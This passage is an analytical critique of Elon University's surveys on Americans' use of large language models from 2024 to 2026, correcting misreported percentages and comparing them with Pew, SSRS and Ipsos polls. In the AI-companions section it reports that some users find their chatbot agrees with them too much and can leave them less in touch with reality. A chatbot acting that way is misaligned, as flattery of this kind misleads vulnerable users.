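Rainie's report wrongly says that 23% had made a significant mistake or bad decision "a lot of the time or sometimes". In the topline, only about 11% gave those answers, and the 23% also includes people who answered "not very often". The report also says that "additional respondents" had these experiences "but not very often", although the published percentages already include them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) repeats both errors in the web version.

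The summary at the front of the report is correct, because it says only that 23% made such a mistake. For serious mistakes, the share of users who ever made one is arguably the more useful number, since one bad medical or financial decision can do lasting harm. The equivalent number for laziness is less informative, because half of users had felt lazy at some point but only a quarter had felt so more than rarely, and occasionally feeling lazy may not mean much.

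Rainie also counts the weakest "yes" for bad experiences but not for feeling understood. Leaving it out both times would give 40% who felt understood and 26% who felt lazy. Including it both times would give 70% and 50%. The summary's published figures, 40% and 50%, make feeling lazy look more common than feeling understood, though it is less common on either consistent count.

Elon University's press release has two smaller errors. It says that 57% of users find their LLM confident "at least some of the time", though the question did not ask how often. It also says that 45% expect LLMs to considerably change their leisure time, but the figure in the topline results is 43%.

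### Did respondents understand the questions?

SSRS asked whether people ever use "specialized language models" that focus on particular activities, and 80% of users said they did for research, 75% for writing and 42% for computer programming. These figures are hard to believe, but Rainie takes them as evidence of the "explosive growth" of LLMs that specialize in subjects such as law, chemistry or climate.

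But when SSRS asked half the sample whether they used any LLM to write or check computer code, only 23% said yes. That is 19 points lower than the share who said they used specialized programming models, which makes little sense, and the gap is too large to blame on chance. The answers about research have a similar problem. According to Rainie's topline, 50% of users used specialized research models at least several times a week, but only 52% used LLMs of any kind that often. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone who used LLMs that often would also have to use specialized research models that often.

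More likely, many respondents took the question to mean "Do you use ChatGPT or something like it for research?" Unlike the screening question, it gave no examples of products. The terms are unfamiliar even to many people who use the technology. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% knew, and among those who used AI daily, only 41% did.

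SSRS asked about use of "LLM and other artificial intelligence capabilities" in email, photo editors and similar tools, but Rainie reports the answers as use of LLMs alone. For example, he reports that 58% had used LLM apps in photo-editing software. Some of those people may only have used AI to remove a stranger from a photo, which does not require a language model.

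## What the later surveys add, and whether use has grown

The center has published three figures for AI use among adults: 23% in April 2024, 52% in January 2025 and 65% in May 2026. Use has grown, but each figure comes from a different question, and the 23% figure also appears in a conflicting version.

### The 23% and the 41%

In their 2024 report, Rainie and Husser write that 23% of U.S. adults have used an LLM or chatbot, but a chart near the end shows 41% answering yes. According to a note on the chart, the question went only to people who had heard at least a little about AI. They made up about 90% of adults, so the chart implies that about 37% of all adults had used an LLM or chatbot (0.41 × 0.90).

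The note is wrong. According to the Elon University Poll's topline, Ipsos asked the question only of people who interacted with AI at least a few times a month, who were 56% of adults. Because 41% of that group is about 23% of all adults, the text and the chart agree once the base is corrected.

The 23% is still too low, because it counts everyone Ipsos did not ask as a non-user. Another 16% of adults said they interacted with AI about once a month or less, and some of them had probably tried ChatGPT. If they had tried it at the same rate as the more frequent users, the total would be about 30%. Pew Research Center (2024) found in February 2024 that 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, which also suggests that more than 23% had used some chatbot.

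### From "ever" to "in the past week"

Rainie and Anderson describe the 65% who used an LLM in the past week as "up from 52% in early 2025", but the 52% were people who ever use one, so the comparison understates the growth. In January 2025, 27% of adults used an LLM several times a week or more, and 25% used one less often. Some of the second group would have used one in any given week, so weekly use was between 27% and 52%. That would mean it rose by at least 13 points by May 2026, and possibly by more than 30.

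Another difference probably has the opposite effect, making growth look larger. In January 2025, SSRS asked a single question about "large language models", with a few examples. The 2026 results are broken down by product, with 43% of adults using ChatGPT in the past week, 38% Gemini, 19% Copilot and 13% Meta AI. A list of products can remind people of tools they would otherwise forget, such as the Meta AI assistant inside Facebook and Instagram.

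SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), part of a commercial tracking service, also reports the 65%. Its dates, May 14–18, and the seven products it names match the center's, so the two probably used many of the same interviews. If so, the center's respondents would have come from a probability panel, although SSRS mentions about 1,000 adults and the center 1,505, including its oversample. The tracker would also not be independent confirmation of the 65%.

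An earlier survey in the same tracker put weekly use at 52% in February 2026 (SSRS, 2026), which happens to equal the center's figure for January 2025. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) compares February with May directly and shows a rise of 13 points. With about 1,000 people in each survey, a rise this large is much more than chance would normally produce. Gemini gained the most, from 26% to 38%, while ChatGPT went from 36% to 43%.

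### What other pollsters found

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) compares a February 2026 survey with one from 2024, when a third of adults had used a chatbot. The 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of ±1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline). A March 2026 survey by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI asked about AI use in the past week, as the SSRS tracker did.

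| Date | Pollster | Measure | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pew Research Center | Have ever used ChatGPT | 23% |
| April 2024 | Elon University Poll | Have ever used a chatbot (asked of 56% of adults) | 23% |
| 2024 | Pew Research Center | Have ever used a chatbot | About 33% |
| January 2025 | Rainie | Ever use an LLM | 52% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Ever use a chatbot | About 49% |
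| February 2026 | SSRS | Used an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | Used an AI service in the past week | About 50% |
| May 2026 | Rainie and Anderson | Used an LLM in the past week | 65% |

Pew's wording changed too. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes people who had since stopped. In 2026 it reported how many "ever use" one. The newer wording is narrower, so Pew's series may also understate growth. Pew asked the 2024 question only of people who had heard of chatbots, but that should matter little, since few others would have knowingly used one.

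Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier. Pew's figure for February 2026 is slightly lower than Elon's for January 2025, even though the questions are similar and use was growing. It is also slightly lower than the SSRS figure for weekly use in the same month. If both polls measured the same thing, Pew's figure should be at least as high, because it would include all weekly users. People may well think of "AI chatbots" as a narrower category than AI platforms, or forget occasional use unless a pollster names the product.

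People probably remember frequent use more easily. In January 2025, 17% of adults in the Elon survey used an LLM at least daily. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) put the figure for chatbots at 24% in February 2026. The two figures come from different pollsters, but the increase is consistent with the rises in Pew's own series and in the SSRS tracker. The jump to 65% is less certain, because it comes from one round of interviews and Ipsos had found about 50% ten weeks earlier.

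### Was it the fastest adoption ever?

When the January 2025 survey came out, Rainie called the rise of LLMs "historic". He said that in less than two and a half years, half of adults reported having used them, and that "few, if any" technologies had spread through the whole population that fast. The Hill quoted the passage.

Adoption was fast, but how fast depends on how one measures use. By Pew's count, chatbots reached half of adults only around February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Elon's count reached half sooner, but nearly half of the users it counted used LLMs less than several times a week. A fair comparison with the smartphone or the internet would need the same definition of use and the same kind of starting point for each. Counting from ChatGPT's release begins when the technology became a popular product, whereas counting the internet from its first networks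 would add decades in which the public had no access.

LLMs were also easier to start using than most earlier technologies. People could open ChatGPT on a phone or computer they already owned, and 80% of users in January 2025 used only free versions. Buying a first computer was a much bigger step. It is therefore plausible that people tried "few, if any" earlier technologies as quickly, but the survey can't establish that they tried LLMs faster than any earlier technology, or that they came to rely on LLMs faster.

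### Questions asked twice

Several questions from January 2025 returned in May 2026. All the figures below are percentages of LLM users.

| | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think LLMs are smarter than they are | 49% | 56% |
| Felt lazy or took a too-easy shortcut | 50% | 51% |
| Felt they were cheating | 35% | 39% |
| Felt too dependent on LLMs | 33% | 39% |
| Felt manipulated | 21% | 22% |
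| LLMs helped with a medical condition | 37% | 49% |
| LLMs helped them upgrade job skills | 41% | 44% |
| LLMs helped with a major financial decision | 25% | 29% |
| LLMs helped them decide where to live | 18% | 17% |

The four figures for bad experiences probably barely changed between the January survey and 2026. The January figures include people who answered "not very often", and the 2026 figures probably do too. Rainie and Anderson describe the 51% who felt lazy in 2026 as feeling so "at least some of the time", which, read literally, would leave those people out, but Rainie used similarly misleading words for the full totals in 2025. If the 2026 figures do leave them out, the comparable January figures are only about half as large, and all four have roughly doubled or more.

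To compare two separate surveys, one squares their margins of error, adds them and takes the square root. The January margin for all users was ±5.1 points. If the design effect for the 1,163 users in 2026 was about 1.5, their margin was ±3.5, and the margin for the difference is

√(5.1² + 3.5²) = 6.2 points

The 7-point rise in the share who think LLMs are smarter is therefore slightly more than chance would normally produce. This result depends little on the assumed design effect, which would have to be about 2.8 for the margin of error to equal the rise. The 6-point rise in dependence is within chance error. SSRS asked only 261 users that question in January, and the margin of error for that sample, ±7.0 points, is larger than the rise even before adding any uncertainty from 2026. The 1-point change in feeling manipulated is too small to distinguish from chance.

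The rise in users calling LLMs "smarter" could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Many people started using LLMs between the two surveys, and some light users may have stopped. If the 2026 group consists of people who used an LLM in the past week, it also leaves out many of the occasional users who made up almost half of the January sample. Heavy users tend to rate AI more highly, so these differences could account for part of the rise. The models had also improved a great deal by then, which could be another reason more people found them smarter.

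The largest change in the table is the 12-point rise in help with medical conditions, about twice the margin of error for the difference. The January question asked whether an LLM had "ever" helped, so the share should grow as people have more time to fall ill and ask an LLM about it. Still, almost half of users now say an LLM has played some part in their medical care.

Some figures in the 2026 summaries need correcting. Rainie and Anderson report that 73% of users think chatbots have better ideas than they do at least a small amount of the time, but the three answers that should make up this total (8%, 31% and 30%) add up to 69%. The share who had help with a career change is 34% in their report but 31% on their web page. It was 28% in January 2025, so the rise is either 6 points or 3, and neither exceeds chance error.

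### AI companions

The companions survey of May 2026 found that 27% of adult internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI, a widely quoted figure. This group consists of people who used LLMs at least occasionally and had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. Rainie and Husser list the purposes and the share of the group who had used AI for each.

| Purpose | Share of companion users |
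|---|---|
| To amuse or entertain themselves | 66% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% |
| To discuss feelings or things on their mind | 32% |
| To share thoughts and experiences | 29% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% |
| To roleplay scenarios they might face | 17% |
| Romantic chat | 9% |

The first purpose makes the definition so broad that someone who once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem counts as an "AI companion user". Elon University nevertheless describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. Only about 5% of adult internet users (20% of the 27%) had turned to AI because they were lonely, and about 2% had used it for romantic chat.

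Many of the least frequent users must have qualified through entertainment alone, though the number for the group as a whole is unclear. Among people who use chatbots only a few times a year, 76% had used AI for entertainment. Their percentages for the other six purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% of them had used it for none of those six.

The 27% is also hard to reconcile with the center's other survey from the same month, in which 52% of LLM users used the models for entertainment. If at least 65% of adults were users, then at least 34% of adults used LLMs for entertainment, which is more than the 27% who supposedly used them for any of the seven purposes. The surveys differ in wording and recruitment methods, and either difference could explain the gap.

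Asked whether they consider AI to be a friend, 31% of the group said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was "more complicated than that". Elon University rounds the 31% up to a third. Those who said yes make up about 8% of adult internet users. When Rainie and Husser offered three descriptions of the relationship, only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante", 38% chose a tool with which they sometimes have friendly conversations, and 45% chose just a tool. Some people evidently call AI a friend when the choice is yes or no but choose a milder description when one is offered.

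Most of the group (59%) would still rather talk with friends or family than with AI, while 11% prefer AI and 27% value both similarly. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

A smaller number seem to depend on AI more. In the written answers, one person said poor health had left them isolated and they relied on AI for their social needs. Others said they told it about suicidal thoughts because it would not judge them or act on what they said. Of the group, 35% said their chatbot agrees with them too much at times, and 15% said it sometimes makes them feel less in touch with reality. These problems may be serious for the people who have them, even though 27% is too high an estimate of how many Americans have an AI companion.

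### What people expect

Americans have been pessimistic about AI's effects on people in each of the later surveys. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked how AI would affect twelve human abilities and traits by 2035. For the capacity and willingness to think deeply, 53% expected more negative change than positive, and 14% expected the reverse. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones for all twelve. The result was closest for curiosity and the capacity to learn (38% negative, 24% positive) and most negative for social and emotional intelligence (55% to 9%).

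But only 25% of the same respondents expected AI to change "the essence of being human" mostly for the worse overall. The largest group, 41%, expected fairly equal changes for better and worse, while 20% did not know, 9% said mostly for the better and 5% expected little or no change. Many people must have expected AI to harm particular abilities without expecting the overall result to be bad.

The May 2026 question about purpose did not allow such answers. Respondents chose between a statement that AI will take over "most tasks" from people and so "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" and a statement that it will relieve people of "most routine tasks" and so help them find "greater purpose and meaning".

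The first statement was chosen by 64% of respondents and the second by 36%. The statements also contain different predictions about work, because "most tasks" covers much more of what people do than "most routine tasks". Respondents who expected AI to do neither, or who thought it would give some people more purpose and others less, had no good answer to choose.

The July 2025 survey had a similar item on "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life", with more answers to choose from. Of those surveyed, 42% expected more negative change, 9% more positive change, 25% an equal amount of both and 10% little or no change, while 13% didn't know. If opinion stayed the same, the two-way choice added 22 points to the negative share, making it a clear majority at 64%, and 27 points to the positive share, quadrupling it to 36%. The 64% is therefore not evidence that people became more worried between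 the two surveys.

In May 2026, 46% of respondents were not confident that others would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, while 15% were confident. The other 39% were somewhere in between or had no opinion. Respondents were more negative about human relationships, with 69% saying AI would weaken the bonds between people (33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat").

The most lopsided result comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's work survey of October 2026, in which 83% of adults said they expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The share was nearly as high, at 80%, among those who had used an LLM in the previous week. In January 2025, 59% of LLM users thought it likely that LLMs would cause a significant net loss of jobs. That gap is too large to be chance, but the older question was narrower, because it specified a "significant number" of jobs and covered only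 LLMs rather than all AI.

Large majorities also expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle (68%) and most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling (62%). In addition, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. Someone could agree with that while thinking AI will make work more interesting, so the result doesn't show that 65% expect this loss to happen. Adults were much more evenly divided on whether AI will make it easier or harder for workers to flourish five years from now, with 26% saying easier and 34% harder.

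### Fears for people, benefits for oneself

LLM users describe their own experience much more positively. In May 2026, they said whether AI had improved or worsened various abilities of theirs, several similar to those the public had judged in July 2025.

| Ability | All adults on people by 2035 (more positive / more negative) | LLM users on themselves (improved / worsened) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 17% / 45% | 45% / 8% |
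| Decision-making | 16% / 48% | 39% / 6% |
| Deep or critical thinking | 14% / 53% | 42% / 8% |
| Confidence | 17% / 43% | 37% / 7% |
| Social skills | 9% / 55% | 18% / 9% |

The two columns are consistent. The first covers everyone's guesses about 2035, while the second covers only people who have chosen to use LLMs so far. People who found that LLMs made them worse at thinking may have stopped using them. Users can also be right that AI has helped them and still expect it to do harm once it can do much more.

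Some of the contrast probably arises because people judge themselves more kindly than others, as respondents did in 2024 on spotting fakes. In May 2026, only 15% of adults were confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. Similarly, in the October survey, 50% of workers were very or extremely confident that they could adapt their skills in their current job, although 52% of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

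A decline in one's own thinking is also hard to notice. Someone who gets better answers with an LLM may conclude that their critical thinking has improved when only the answers have. The finding that 39% of users feel too dependent on LLMs is some reason to doubt the favorable ratings, though a survey would have to test how well people think without the model to settle the matter. However, 66% of users said they check AI answers against other sources, and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly, so many don't simply accept what chatbots tell them.
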